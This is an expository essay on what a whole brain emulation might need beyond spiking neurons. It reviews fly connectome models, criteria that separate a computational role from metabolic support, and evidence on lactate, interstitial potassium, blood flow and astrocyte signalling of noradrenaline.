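# Glia, Neuromodulators, Hormones and Electric Fields: What a Brain Emulation May Need Besides Spiking Neurons

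## What a spiking-network emulation includes and leaves out

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain onto a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that works the way that brain does. It remains a goal, and the most advanced attempts involve worms and flies.

Most brain emulation designs start from neurons, the cells that carry the brain's fast electrical signals. A neuron has a small voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage rises above a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along the neuron's fibre to synapses, the contacts where it releases chemicals onto other neurons. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to each other and through how many synapses. A spiking-network emulation runs such a map on a computer, using only simplified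 neurons that exchange spikes through synapses.

Real brains contain much more than spiking neurons. Glia are brain cells other than neurons. They surround neurons and synapses, take up and release chemicals, and in vertebrates wrap nerve fibres in insulation. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and noradrenaline, change how neurons respond or how strongly they connect, usually more slowly than an ordinary synaptic signal. Hormones arrive in the blood from glands and other organs, and their levels vary with hunger, stress and the time of day. Active neurons also produce weak electric fields in the fluid between cells, which can shift the voltage of neighbouring neurons without a synapse. Some theorists hold that the brain's electromagnetic field is the seat of consciousness, and on some versions of that view no digital computer could supply such a field.

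### Emulation, simulation and scale separation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another machine's software by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, carried the idea over to brains. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. A footnote gives the formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, let I be its input, and let a rule f give the next state:

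$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$$

A model with state X and rule F simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F also matches the brain's rule f under a one-to-one mapping between brain states and model states. Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model and the brain diverge. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than that noise.

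*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, and both it and an emulation give good answers within the range of the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

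Their definition, like the earlier one, applies "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Every model leaves something out, so some level must be chosen, but a modeller can't choose it just for convenience. The choice works only where there is scale separation, meaning that the variables at the chosen level can be predicted from their current values without finer detail. In a laser, for example, one can predict how the modes of light grow and decay without following each atom. A computer also has such a level, which is why a software emulator tracks bits and ignores currents. Turbulent fluid does not, because small eddies keep changing what the large ones do. If the brain's spikes can't be predicted without finer detail either, a spiking network may still reproduce some behaviour, but on Sandberg and Bostrom's account it cannot become an emulation.

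Hormones and many neuromodulators raise a problem that doesn't appear in the laser example. They often change more slowly and act more widely than spikes, so a spiking network that omits them is missing coarse-scale variables as well as finer detail. Leaving out a slow variable does little harm over one second, because it barely changes, but it can change a lot over an afternoon. A spiking network could therefore predict its own future quite well in short runs and badly in long ones, which matters for interpreting the fly results below.

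### The integrate-and-fire equation

The usual simplified neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for an entire fly brain. For neuron i the model has two equations:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv_i}{dt} = -(v_i - V_{rest}) + g_i \qquad\qquad \tau_s \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

- v_i is the membrane voltage, and V_rest = −52 mV is the value to which it returns without input.
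- g_i is the drive from synapses. The paper calls it a conductance, but it has units of voltage and acts as a push on v_i.
- τ_m = 20 ms is the membrane time constant, which sets how fast the voltage responds and leaks away. τ_s = 5 ms sets how fast the synaptic drive fades.
- w_ji is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. When j fires, g_i jumps by w_ji after a delay of 1.8 ms.
- When v_i reaches the threshold of −45 mV, the neuron fires, its voltage resets to −52 mV, and it stays there for a refractory period of 2.2 ms.

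Suppose steady input holds g at 10 mV. With this model's weight of 0.275 mV per synapse, that takes about 73 excitatory synapses, each active 100 times a second. Starting from rest at −52 mV, the voltage rises by 10 × (1 − e^(−t/20)) mV after t milliseconds. It reaches the 7 mV rise needed to fire after 20 × ln(10/3), or 24.1 ms. With the refractory period included, the neuron fires about 38 times a second. If g stayed at 6 mV, the neuron would never fire.

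Including any of the omitted factors would mean changing one of these quantities or adding a term. The sizes in the table are illustrative and are not estimates of the real effects.

| Change to the model | A factor that could cause it | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.1 ms |
| Weights 10% larger, so g = 11 mV | Glia or neuromodulators acting at synapses | 20.2 ms |
| Threshold 1 mV lower | Neuromodulators or hormones acting on ion channels | 18.3 ms |
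| Leakier membrane: τ_m = 15 ms, g = 7.5 mV | Neuromodulators that open ion channels | 40.6 ms |
| Extra field term of +0.5 mV on the right-hand side | Electric field of neighbouring neurons | 22.0 ms |

A leakier membrane shortens the time constant, which alone would speed the neuron up, but it also weakens the effect of a given input current, and here the second effect is larger.

Conduction delays can determine whether a neuron fires. In this model, a single volley from about 162 excitatory synapses is just enough to make a resting neuron fire. If signals from two groups of 85 synapses arrive together, the neuron spikes, but if one group's signals arrive 10 ms late, the voltage peaks near −45.4 mV and the neuron does not spike. Glia that change a fibre's insulation also change its conduction speed, so they could affect whether the neuron fires.

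None of this is hard to program, but turning a constant into a variable takes more knowledge. A dopamine level, for example, would need its own equation, with release when dopamine neurons fire and decay over some period, plus a list of which neurons respond and how. Until a modeller adds these, the network behaves as though its dopamine level stayed constant for the whole run.

### The fly brain model of 2024

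The wiring in Shiu and colleagues' model comes from FlyWire, a project that reconstructed an adult fruit fly's brain from electron microscope images. The model has 127,400 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Each weight is a synapse count multiplied by 0.275 mV, and its sign depends on the sending neuron's predicted transmitter. Neurons that mostly release GABA or glutamate are inhibitory, and all others are excitatory. The excitatory neurons include those predicted to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (an insect relative of noradrenaline), which make up about 7% of the total. The model therefore contains cells that release neuromodulators but treats them only as sources of fast excitation.

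The team tuned only one number, the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing at 100 Hz would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other parameters came from earlier work on flies. Sugar input activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights.

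The team could check 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% held. Many of these came from a screen in which they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for proboscis extension. At the main setting, the model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 had some. These results are good, but only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, so always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding the screen, 84% of the predictions held. I think that figure and a few predictions that nobody had reason to expect are better evidence.

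For example, the model predicted that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood class of taste neurons, would suppress feeding, but weakly enough that a strong sugar stimulus would override them. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model's failures are just as useful. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but the model did not predict this. Phantom is inhibitory and probably works by silencing another inhibitory cell. Every neuron in the model is inactive until something drives it, so there was no activity to silence. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which matters for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. The team suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often act outside synapses. When they blocked an enzyme that neurons need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea cells alone,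 the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. The model therefore probably got Usnea wrong because it leaves out neuropeptides.

Shiu and colleagues say their model also leaves out neuromodulation, internal state, the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

### Putting the model in a body

Several groups have since connected models of this kind to a simulated fly body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the best-known case, on which Shiu also worked. Events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons in the 2024 model. Every 15 ms, the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and passes it to controllers that can already produce walking or grooming movements. The company acknowledges that internal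 state, plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

Its chief executive made a larger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), crediting the virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the share of the 2024 predictions that held, but those predictions concerned a brain model with no body. Critics mostly objected to the controllers. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written two weeks after the announcement, argued that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The virtual fly also lacked a nerve cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements in a real fly. Carboncopies, a group concerned with brain emulation, asked for agreed definitions and success criteria. Brunton, Abe and colleagues then demonstrated the point in a preprint by getting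 a network based on a worm's connectome to steer a fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

Later models added the nerve cord. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) kept the 2024 parameters and simulated 172,433 neurons. They tested 15 pathways whose role in the animal is known, and 7 met criteria set in advance. One failure was the last step of the escape pathway, from which signals reach the motor neuron for jumping. This step worked only after they added a connection by hand to represent a gap junction. When the model controlled a body, it reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for a network with rewired connections.

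*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt the experiment and weakened its apparently strong support for wiring alone. In this version, a hand-written steering rule navigated, and the network contributed a single number for how attractive the odour was. With the rule off, the fly did no better than a random walk. With the number fixed, a fly with a shuffled network found as many sources as one with the intact network. This control is hard to explain away, although the rebuild is imperfect: its intact fly reached 22.8 sources, short of Muñoz Arias's own target, compared with about 30 in the original.

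Muñoz Arias also ran two complete fly connectomes, one female and one male. Both drove the proboscis in response to sugar, and both resisted a push on a leg joint. Neither produced coordinated walking or stable flight. He offers three explanations: synapse counts are a poor guide to synaptic strength, the body model's mechanics may be wrong, and the emulations leave out neuromodulation, plasticity and most gap junctions. His experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so the failure to walk is weak evidence about neuromodulators.

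### Why feeding and grooming are a limited test

The fly model has no glia, hormones, electric fields or proper neuromodulators, yet it identifies most of the neurons that matter when a fly extends its proboscis in response to sugar or grooms after its antenna is disturbed. But Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates or precise timing.

But these are short paths from sense organ to muscle, and each simulated trial lasted one second. The 2024 model also cannot store a memory in its synapses, because their weights never change. Minnick and colleagues got their fly to turn away from an odour it had approached, but they had to add a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses. Even then, the learning was specific to an odour only after they scaled one class of connections down to 15% of its original strength. Their result gives some support to the idea of adding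 neuromodulators in simplified form, but it is not evidence that learning can work without them.

Moods and changes of state have a similar problem. A mood lasts for hours and biases many responses at once, but v and g in the equations fade within tens of milliseconds. Only activity circulating in loops could last longer. Minnick and colleagues found one such loop in the smell pathway, but its activity is a fault in the model and does not resemble a mood. A faint input activated about two-thirds of the cells that normally encode odours sparsely, and they stayed active after the input stopped.

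The experiments also controlled the flies' internal state. Shiu and colleagues made flies thirsty before the water-tasting tests by keeping them for three hours in a chamber with a drying agent. Before the tests of Ir94e neurons on sugar, the flies had drunk their fill. A modeller can imitate some of this by turning the taste neurons' firing up or down by hand, since hunger and thirst act largely on those neurons. The model can't make that adjustment itself, so it would predict the same response for a thirsty fly as for one that had just drunk.

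## Telling a computational role from metabolic support

A factor doesn't belong in an emulation just because thought stops without it. Otherwise, an emulation would need oxygen, glucose and a working heart. The fly model has no oxygen supply, and nobody counts that as a fault, even though a living brain depends on oxygen more urgently than on any neuropeptide. A person whose brain stops receiving oxygenated blood loses consciousness within seconds.

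A brain can need something that plays no part in its computation. It needs oxygen much as a desktop computer needs electricity, and an engineer who emulates the computer copies its logic but leaves out the power station. Much of the evidence about glia, hormones and the other factors comes from experiments in which researchers block something and the animal forgets or stops responding. Such a result could mean that the factor shapes what neurons compute. It could also mean that the factor provides metabolic support, which keeps neurons alive and working without its variations shaping what they compute.

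### Four criteria and their counterexamples

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability for deciding whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind an activity. The part must lie inside the system, changing the part must change the activity, and changing the activity must change the part. Neurons in the rat hippocampus meet this criterion for navigation, because silencing them disrupts navigation and making the rat navigate changes their firing.

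Blood flow also meets Craver's criterion. Restricting the blood supply to the visual cortex impairs sight, and showing someone a picture increases blood flow there. Blood flow may be part of the mechanism of seeing, but a mechanism can include its own energy supply. The criterion identifies the parts of a mechanism but doesn't determine which of them compute.

James Woodward's notion of causal specificity, which he set out in *Causation in Biology* (2010), gets closer. A radio's on/off switch and its tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the switch only determines whether there is sound, while each position of the dial selects a different station. A cause is specific, in this sense, when many of its values map to many values of the effect. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), turned the idea into a number:

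$$I(\hat{C};E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, in bits, and the last term is the uncertainty that remains after an experimenter sets the cause. The hat on C means that the cause is set and not just observed, so a mere correlation scores zero. A radio dial with 16 equally likely positions and a different station at each scores 4 bits, while an on/off switch scores at most 1. If a brain's oxygen supply failed one time in a thousand, and all function stopped when it did, oxygen would score about 0.01 bits. The score depends on how often each value occurs, so oxygen would score a full bit if failure and supply were equally likely.

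Specificity can give both false positives and false negatives as a test for a computational role. Cooling a neuron gradually slows its ion channels, so different temperatures produce different spike timings, but there is little reason to think that the brain uses its own temperature to carry information. A transistor in a processor has only two useful states, yet it is plainly part of the computation.

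In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a physical system computes when its function is to manipulate some variable according to a rule that depends only on differences in the variable's values, not on what carries them. He calls this medium independence. Voltages, gears and water levels can all carry out the same addition. Digestion is not medium-independent because a stomach has to break down actual food, and neither is a cell's use of oxygen, because the cell needs the chemical itself. The criterion is harder to apply than it looks because it sorts roles, not substances, and one substance can have both kinds of role. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, acts as a signal when it binds to a receptor and as fuel when an astrocyte (a star-shaped glial cell whose fine processes contact many synapses) takes it up and burns it.

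For emulation, the most direct test is to clamp a factor, which means holding it at a constant normal value, and check whether the neurons still compute the same things. If they do, the modeller can keep the constant. A model that omits a factor has already clamped it, as the fly model does with dopamine.

Even if clamping a factor has an effect, the factor may not be a signal. If an experimenter fixes blood flow at its resting rate, for example, a highly active patch of cortex may compute badly because it lacks oxygen. A fair test in tissue therefore needs to hold the factor at a level high enough for peak demand. Simulated neurons don't need oxygen, so a modeller can assume the supply is always sufficient. Duration also matters, because a one-minute test will miss a factor that normally changes over a whole day.

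### Blood flow

When neurons in one region become more active, nearby vessels widen and extra blood flows in. Functional MRI relies on this response to image brain activity. Physiologists usually treat the extra flow as metabolic support for the active neurons. Moore and Cao (2007), in *The Hemo-Neural Hypothesis*, proposed that blood flow also takes part in information processing by modulating neurons. It might do so by delivering molecules that diffuse into the tissue, by pressing on cells or changing their temperature, or indirectly through astrocytes. They predicted that the inflow would change the gain of local circuits, meaning how strongly they respond to a given input, and so affect how well an animal detects a faint touch.

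Part of their case was that more blood seems to flow in than metabolism requires. *Cognition is entangled with metabolism* (2023) also notes that blood flow greatly exceeds the oxygen needs of the active neurons. This is weak evidence that blood flow acts as a signal, because the excess would also protect the cells farthest from a vessel.

Sirotin and Das observed blood flow and neural activity together through transparent windows over the visual cortex of two rhesus monkeys. Discover's *Pre-emptive blood flow raises big questions about fMRI* reported that one component of the blood signal reliably matched the neurons' activity. Another, equally strong, matched no local activity and seemed to prepare the region for a task that the monkeys expected. Blood flow can therefore vary independently of nearby neurons, as it would have to if it carried information of its own. But a strong inflow without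 matching neural activity suggests that blood does not drive neurons to fire. A change in gain might stay hidden until a stimulus arrived, so the experiment rules out neither the hypothesis nor the simpler idea that the brain delivers fuel early.

Human brain imaging has the same ambiguity. *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks* (2022) reviews evidence that blood signals in some groups of brain regions rise and fall together because of the vessels rather than the neurons. The vessels may be coordinating blood delivery to regions that often work together, or they may be synchronizing the neurons' activity.

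Laboratory preparations give more direct evidence that vessels can affect neurons. Nitric oxide from the cells lining blood vessels can make the voltage of nerve fibres less negative, and changes in blood flow can alter the activity of interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours. But *Spatial and temporal patterns of nitric oxide diffusion and degradation drive emergent cerebrovascular dynamics* (2020), which cites both findings, says that the hemo-neural idea still has no definitive candidate mechanism. *A Network Architecture for Bidirectional Neurovascular Coupling in Rat Whisker Barrel Cortex* (2021) includes feedback from vessels to neurons in a computer model, so adding it to an emulation looks feasible, but it may not make the emulation more accurate. The obvious test of the hemo-neural idea is to hold blood flow steady and ample while an animal tries to detect faint touches.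 None of the studies above did this, so the case for modelling blood vessels is weak for now.

### Lactate from astrocytes

Cells make lactate when they break down sugar, and neurons can burn lactate as fuel. Astrocytes store sugar as glycogen, which adult neurons in the hippocampus lack. In *Astrocyte-neuron lactate transport is required for long-term memory formation* (2011), Suzuki, Stern and colleagues tested whether rats need lactate from this glycogen to remember.

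The team trained rats to avoid a compartment where they had received a foot shock, and measured memory by how long the rats later hesitated before entering. They injected the hippocampus with DAB, a drug that blocks the breakdown of glycogen, fifteen minutes before training. The rats learned normally and still remembered an hour later, but after 24 hours the memory was gone, and a reminder shock did not bring it back. When the team trained the same rats again, they remembered, so the drug hadn't damaged the hippocampus. DAB injected a day after training had no effect.

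Lactate in the fluid of the hippocampus normally rose to 170–190% of its baseline after training, and the drug DAB abolished the rise. Injecting 100 nanomoles of lactate along with DAB restored the memory, but 10 nanomoles did not. Reducing either of two transporters that carry lactate across the membranes of astrocytes also made rats forget. Lactate restored their memory, but an equal-calorie dose of glucose did not. Tripling the glucose dose, which was tested with only one of these two transporters, restored memory at 24 hours but not at seven days. When the transporter that brings lactate into neurons was reduced, neither lactate nor glucose helped.

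This is far better evidence than the oxygen example. Short-term memory survived, and so did ordinary synaptic transmission in anaesthetised rats, so the neurons weren't simply starving. But the evidence doesn't show whether the neurons used lactate as a signal or as fuel. Lactate could act as a signal because it can activate its own receptor and alter the balance of oxidising and reducing chemicals inside a cell.

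Eight years later, the same laboratory concluded that lactate acts as fuel. In *Lactate from astrocytes fuels learning-induced mRNA translation in excitatory and inhibitory neurons*, Descalzi, Gao and colleagues (2019) repeated the DAB experiment but replaced lactate with either pyruvate or a ketone body, which neurons can also use for energy. Both fully rescued the memory, but neither worked when the neurons lacked the transporter that takes them up. The ketone result is stronger evidence, because cells readily convert pyruvate and lactate into each other. DAB also stopped the burst of protein production that learning triggers in the hippocampus, and lactate or pyruvate restored it. Making proteins takes a lot of energy, so these results explain why a fuel shortage could erase memory a day after training but spare it an hour after training.

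A 2013 review, *Brain glycogenolysis, adrenoceptors, pyruvate carboxylase, Na+,K+-ATPase and Marie E. Gibbs' pioneering learning studies*, reports that Newman and colleagues also impaired memory by blocking glycogen breakdown, but could reverse the loss with glucose as well as lactate. They were studying working memory, which lasts only briefly, so short-term and long-term memory may differ less sharply than the 2011 experiments suggest. Researchers still disagree about how much neurons rely on lactate compared with glucose, and about which way lactate mostly travels between neurons and glia.

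By Woodward's criterion, lactate looks more like a switch than a dial. Pyruvate or the ketone body did not improve memory in rats with normal glycogen breakdown, which is what one would expect if they already had enough fuel. However, extra glucose did improve memory in Suzuki and colleagues' control rats, which is harder to explain this way. The rescue experiments also come close to a clamping test, because the injected dose replaced a surge that the brain normally controls, and the rats still remembered. Emulation designers could probably assume enough fuel and leave lactate out.

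This conclusion could be wrong. Noradrenaline, a neuromodulator of arousal, makes astrocytes break down glycogen. If the resulting surge of fuel helps determine which events the brain remembers, an emulation with unlimited fuel might store too much. The experiments can't settle this because the rats had only one event to remember, a shock.

Cells can also turn metabolic supplies into signals. In day-old chicks, Gibbs and colleagues reversed DAB's effect with glutamine, from which neurons make glutamate, and concluded that glycogen mattered partly as raw material for transmitters. According to *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (Squires and Park, 2025), astrocytes also use glucose to make L-serine, the precursor of D-serine, which helps activate an important class of glutamate receptor. A glucose shortage can therefore weaken a signal even if glucose itself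 isn't one. A modeller could still hold glucose constant, as long as the model treats D-serine as a variable wherever its changes matter.

### Ions between cells

About a fifth of the brain's volume is fluid-filled space between cells. Neurons work by letting ions, mainly sodium, potassium and calcium, flow across their membranes, so the ion concentrations in this fluid affect how easily neurons fire. Most simple neuron models treat these concentrations as fixed.

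Ding, O'Donnell and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in the composition of brain interstitial ions control the sleep-wake cycle*, found that the ions in the fluid between brain cells change with sleep. When mice woke, potassium in the fluid rose, calcium and magnesium fell, and the space between cells shrank. Sleep and anaesthesia had the opposite effects. To test whether potassium rose only because neurons were firing more, since each spike releases some potassium, the team blocked spikes in slices of cortex with tetrodotoxin and added neuromodulators associated with waking. Potassium still rose. The team then gave a patch of cortex in sleeping mice the ion mixture of a waking brain, and electrical activity there switched to a waking pattern.

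Imposing the ion mixture changed cortical activity, so the ions are not just a by-product. But Science News' *Ions may be in charge of when you sleep and wake* went too far in presenting the result as evidence that ions, and not nerve cell activity, switch the brain between sleep and waking. Monai (2026), in *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, points out that the mice did not fully wake up. Tetrodotoxin also leaves some transmitter release intact, so the slice experiment doesn't identify which cells raised the potassium.

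Later experiments, described by Monai, raised potassium by a natural amount. When a resting mouse starts to walk, potassium across its sensory and motor cortex rises by about 0.6 to 1.0 millimolar (mM), beginning before the movement. Reproducing a rise of this size moved neurons' voltages closer to threshold, and the same input produced larger responses. In awake mice, the visual cortex responded more strongly to images, and a similar rise in the motor cortex increased movement.

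The size of the effect makes physical sense. Potassium pulls a neuron's voltage towards an equilibrium value that depends on the ratio of potassium outside the cell to potassium inside. If the outside concentration rises from 3 to 4 mM at body temperature, the equilibrium value shifts by

$$\Delta E_K = \frac{RT}{F}\ln\frac{4}{3} \approx 26.7 \times 0.288 \approx 7.7\ \text{mV}$$

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and F the Faraday constant. The neuron's voltage moves less than this because other ions also affect it. Small shifts still matter because, in the fly model's equation, raising V_rest by 1 mV would bring the first spike forward as much as lowering the threshold by 1 mV.

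On the available evidence, potassium probably doesn't carry detailed messages. Its concentration differs mainly between sleep, rest and walking, so it has few values to transmit and would score low on Griffiths and colleagues' measure. Concentrations and effects don't match one-to-one either. Modest rises make neurons more responsive, but at 8–10 mM, well above normal waking levels, some nerve fibres in the hippocampus fail to conduct spikes. Even with a low score, potassium can't safely be held constant in a model. Monai argues that the normal fluid is "not a single fixed point", because it differs between brain states. A model with potassium fixed at the waking value would have the wrong excitability when simulating sleep.

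So potassium may belong in an emulation as a slowly changing parameter, even if it does no computing of its own. It may also need its own equation, because Monai also cites experiments in which changing potassium locally altered the dynamics of noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin. If potassium depended only on the neuromodulators that raise it, a modeller could include its effects in theirs instead.

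One potassium value per brain region might not be enough either. *Extracellular K+ hotspots regulate synaptic integration in the dendrites of pyramidal neurons* (2025) uses a model of neurons in the visual cortex to explore whether the potassium that active synapses release into the tiny space around them changes how nearby stretches of a neuron's branches combine their inputs. This hypothesis has so far been tested only in a model, but if it holds in living brains, potassium would vary with each stimulus and be much more likely to have a computational role.

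### A ladder of evidence

Philosophical criteria help with interpretation, but most experiments on the omitted factors answer narrower questions. They fall roughly into five rungs, from weakest to strongest:

1. The factor varies with behaviour or brain state. The early arrival of blood in the monkeys' visual cortex is evidence of this kind. So is a human finding cited in *Ion concentrations in CSF and serum are differentially and precisely regulated* (2025), that potassium in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is lower in the early morning than in the afternoon. Either could be a by-product of something else.

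2. Raising or activating the factor changes behaviour. It is then more than a by-product, but the experimenter may have used a dose that never occurs in life. Flooding tissue with potassium would disrupt almost any circuit.

3. Blocking the factor changes behaviour. Lactate reaches this rung with unusually good controls. The neuropeptides in the fly's Usnea cells reach it as well. Oxygen would pass just as easily, which is why this rung can't separate computation from support.

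4. The effect occurs at natural strength, and ideally at the natural place and time. The potassium experiments modelled on walking mice meet the requirement for strength. A blocking experiment can miss it, because removing a factor completely is often a much larger change than the brain ever makes.

5. Clamping the factor at a normal constant is not enough. Its variation then makes a difference that no fixed value can supply, and a faithful emulation has to model it as a variable. The constant must be ample, so that the tissue doesn't starve, and the test must last long enough to include the factor's normal changes.

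Ding and colleagues' experiment is a partial example of the fifth rung. They held a patch of sleeping cortex at waking ion concentrations, and it stopped behaving like sleeping cortex, so one fixed set of concentrations can't represent both states. A fuller test would hold the ions at waking values through a whole cycle of sleep and waking, then check whether the animal still learned and remembered normally.

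## How astrocytes sense neurons and act on synapses

Astrocytes respond to chemicals that neurons release, and under some conditions they release chemicals that affect neurons in turn. Each astrocyte fills its own patch of tissue with thin, branching processes. A human astrocyte can reach up to 2 million synapses, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge*. In the mouse cortex, up to 90% of synapses have an astrocyte process beside them, according to the review *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*.

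The best-studied signal in astrocytes, which don't fire spikes, is a rise in calcium inside the cell that can last from seconds to minutes. Noradrenaline is a major trigger. In the usual route, described in *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*, noradrenaline binds to alpha-1 receptors on the astrocyte's surface. The receptors switch on an enzyme that makes the messenger molecule IP3, and IP3 releases calcium from a store inside the cell. Astrocytes also have beta receptors for noradrenaline, which raise another internal messenger, cyclic AMP, and so change the size and duration of later calcium responses.

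At first, researchers could not reliably trigger these signals in live mice by shining light in their eyes or touching their whiskers. In 2013 and 2014, two teams found that startling the mice worked reliably, and their results pointed to noradrenaline as the trigger.

### From noradrenaline to a weaker synapse

In May 2025, Science published three papers on what astrocytes do after such a signal, in mice, zebrafish and fruit flies. The mouse paper traces a complete path from noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American papers) to the synapse:

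1. Neurons of the locus coeruleus release noradrenaline. They normally fire 1 to 3 times a second, with bursts at about 10 Hz.
2. Noradrenaline binds to alpha-1 receptors on astrocytes.
3. Calcium inside the astrocytes rises over seconds.
4. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, leaves the astrocytes.
5. Enzymes outside the cell cut ATP down to AMP and then to adenosine. An enzyme called CD73 does the last step.
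6. Adenosine binds to A1 receptors on presynaptic terminals, the fibre endings that release transmitter.
7. The terminals become less likely to release glutamate when a spike arrives, so the synapse weakens.

Most neuroscientists had assumed a much shorter path, in which noradrenaline acts on receptors on the neurons themselves.

### Deleting the receptor in neurons and in astrocytes

In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, the preprint of the mouse paper, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the two paths in slices of hippocampus. They stimulated fibres from the CA3 region and recorded the response of neurons in the CA1 region. Noradrenaline at 20 micromolar cut the response to about 73% of its starting size, according to the data released with the published version, *Data from: Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses* (2026). At single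 synapses, transmission failed more often but successful signals kept their size, which indicates that the change was in the sending terminal.

Two observations didn't fit a direct action on those terminals. The effect depended on one subtype of alpha-1 receptor, which should increase transmitter release if it were on the terminals. Noradrenaline also reached half its maximal effect only at about 12 times the concentration at which it binds that receptor. The team therefore used viruses to delete the receptor gene in one cell type at a time, and interfered with later steps in the pathway.

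| Intervention in the slice | Weakening of synapses by noradrenaline |
|---|---|
| Receptor deleted in neurons | Same as in controls |
| Receptor deleted in astrocytes | None |
| Astrocyte calcium response cut by 75% | About 21% of the control effect |
| A1 receptors blocked with a drug | None |
| Adenosine broken down by an added enzyme | None |
| Mice born without CD73 | None |

The result in the third row has two possible explanations. The team suppressed the calcium response by giving astrocytes a protein called iβARK, but noradrenaline still weakened synapses by an average of 4.8%. Two other ways of suppressing astrocyte calcium gave the same result. Lefton and colleagues think the small remaining calcium response caused the small remaining effect, since the two were about equally large. They also suggest that astrocytes may account for only 70 to 80% of the effect, with noradrenaline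 producing the rest by acting directly on neurons.

The deletions favour the first reading, because losing the receptor in astrocytes removed the whole effect, while losing it in neurons made no difference. One weakness is that the intact gene fell by only 46% in the neurons the virus had reached. The published version adds a better check by showing that the deletion abolished the small current that noradrenaline normally drives into CA1 neurons. But CA1 neurons are on the receiving side of these synapses, and the weakening happens on the sending side. The adenosine results help here, because a purely direct action on the sending terminals should have persisted without adenosine.

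The same current shows that noradrenaline acts directly on neurons. The university's announcement, *Overlooked cell type orchestrates brain rewiring* (Reynolds, 2025), went too far in presenting noradrenaline as changing brain function through astrocytes and not by acting directly on neurons. The mouse experiments support that claim for the strength of one kind of synapse, but not for how easily neurons fire.

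The size of the effect in a living mouse is also unclear. When the team used light to make locus coeruleus fibres release their own noradrenaline once a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off, but the effect was modest. In that experiment, the team tested the receptor's role only with a drug that blocks it on every cell type. The experiments that deleted the receptor from specific cell types all used the 20-micromolar dose, so the astrocytes' share of the effect at natural noradrenaline levels is still unmeasured.

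### Zebrafish that give up swimming

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, studied most of the same path in behaving animals. Zebrafish larvae hold their position in a current by swimming in the direction that the scenery appears to move. The team fixed larvae in a gel with their tails free and projected a drifting pattern beneath them. In some periods, each swim shifted the pattern as real swimming would. In others, swimming had no effect on the pattern, and the fish first swam harder and then stopped for tens of seconds.

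Noradrenaline neurons in the hindbrain drive both phases through different receptors. A drug that blocks alpha-1 receptors reduced the stopping in 14 fish, compared with 16 controls, but did not affect the burst of effort. A drug that blocks beta receptors weakened the burst in 15 fish but did not reliably change the stopping. Only the stopping seems to depend on astroglia, the fish's counterpart of astrocytes. Astroglial calcium rises too slowly to explain the burst.

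Fluorescent sensors showed ATP building up outside the cells during futile swimming, shortly after calcium rose inside the astroglia. Neurons can also release ATP, but activating astroglia raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons. Giving only the astroglia an extra pump that removes calcium reduced the ATP signal, and the fish stopped swimming for shorter periods. These fish otherwise behaved like their siblings, so general ill health is an unlikely explanation.

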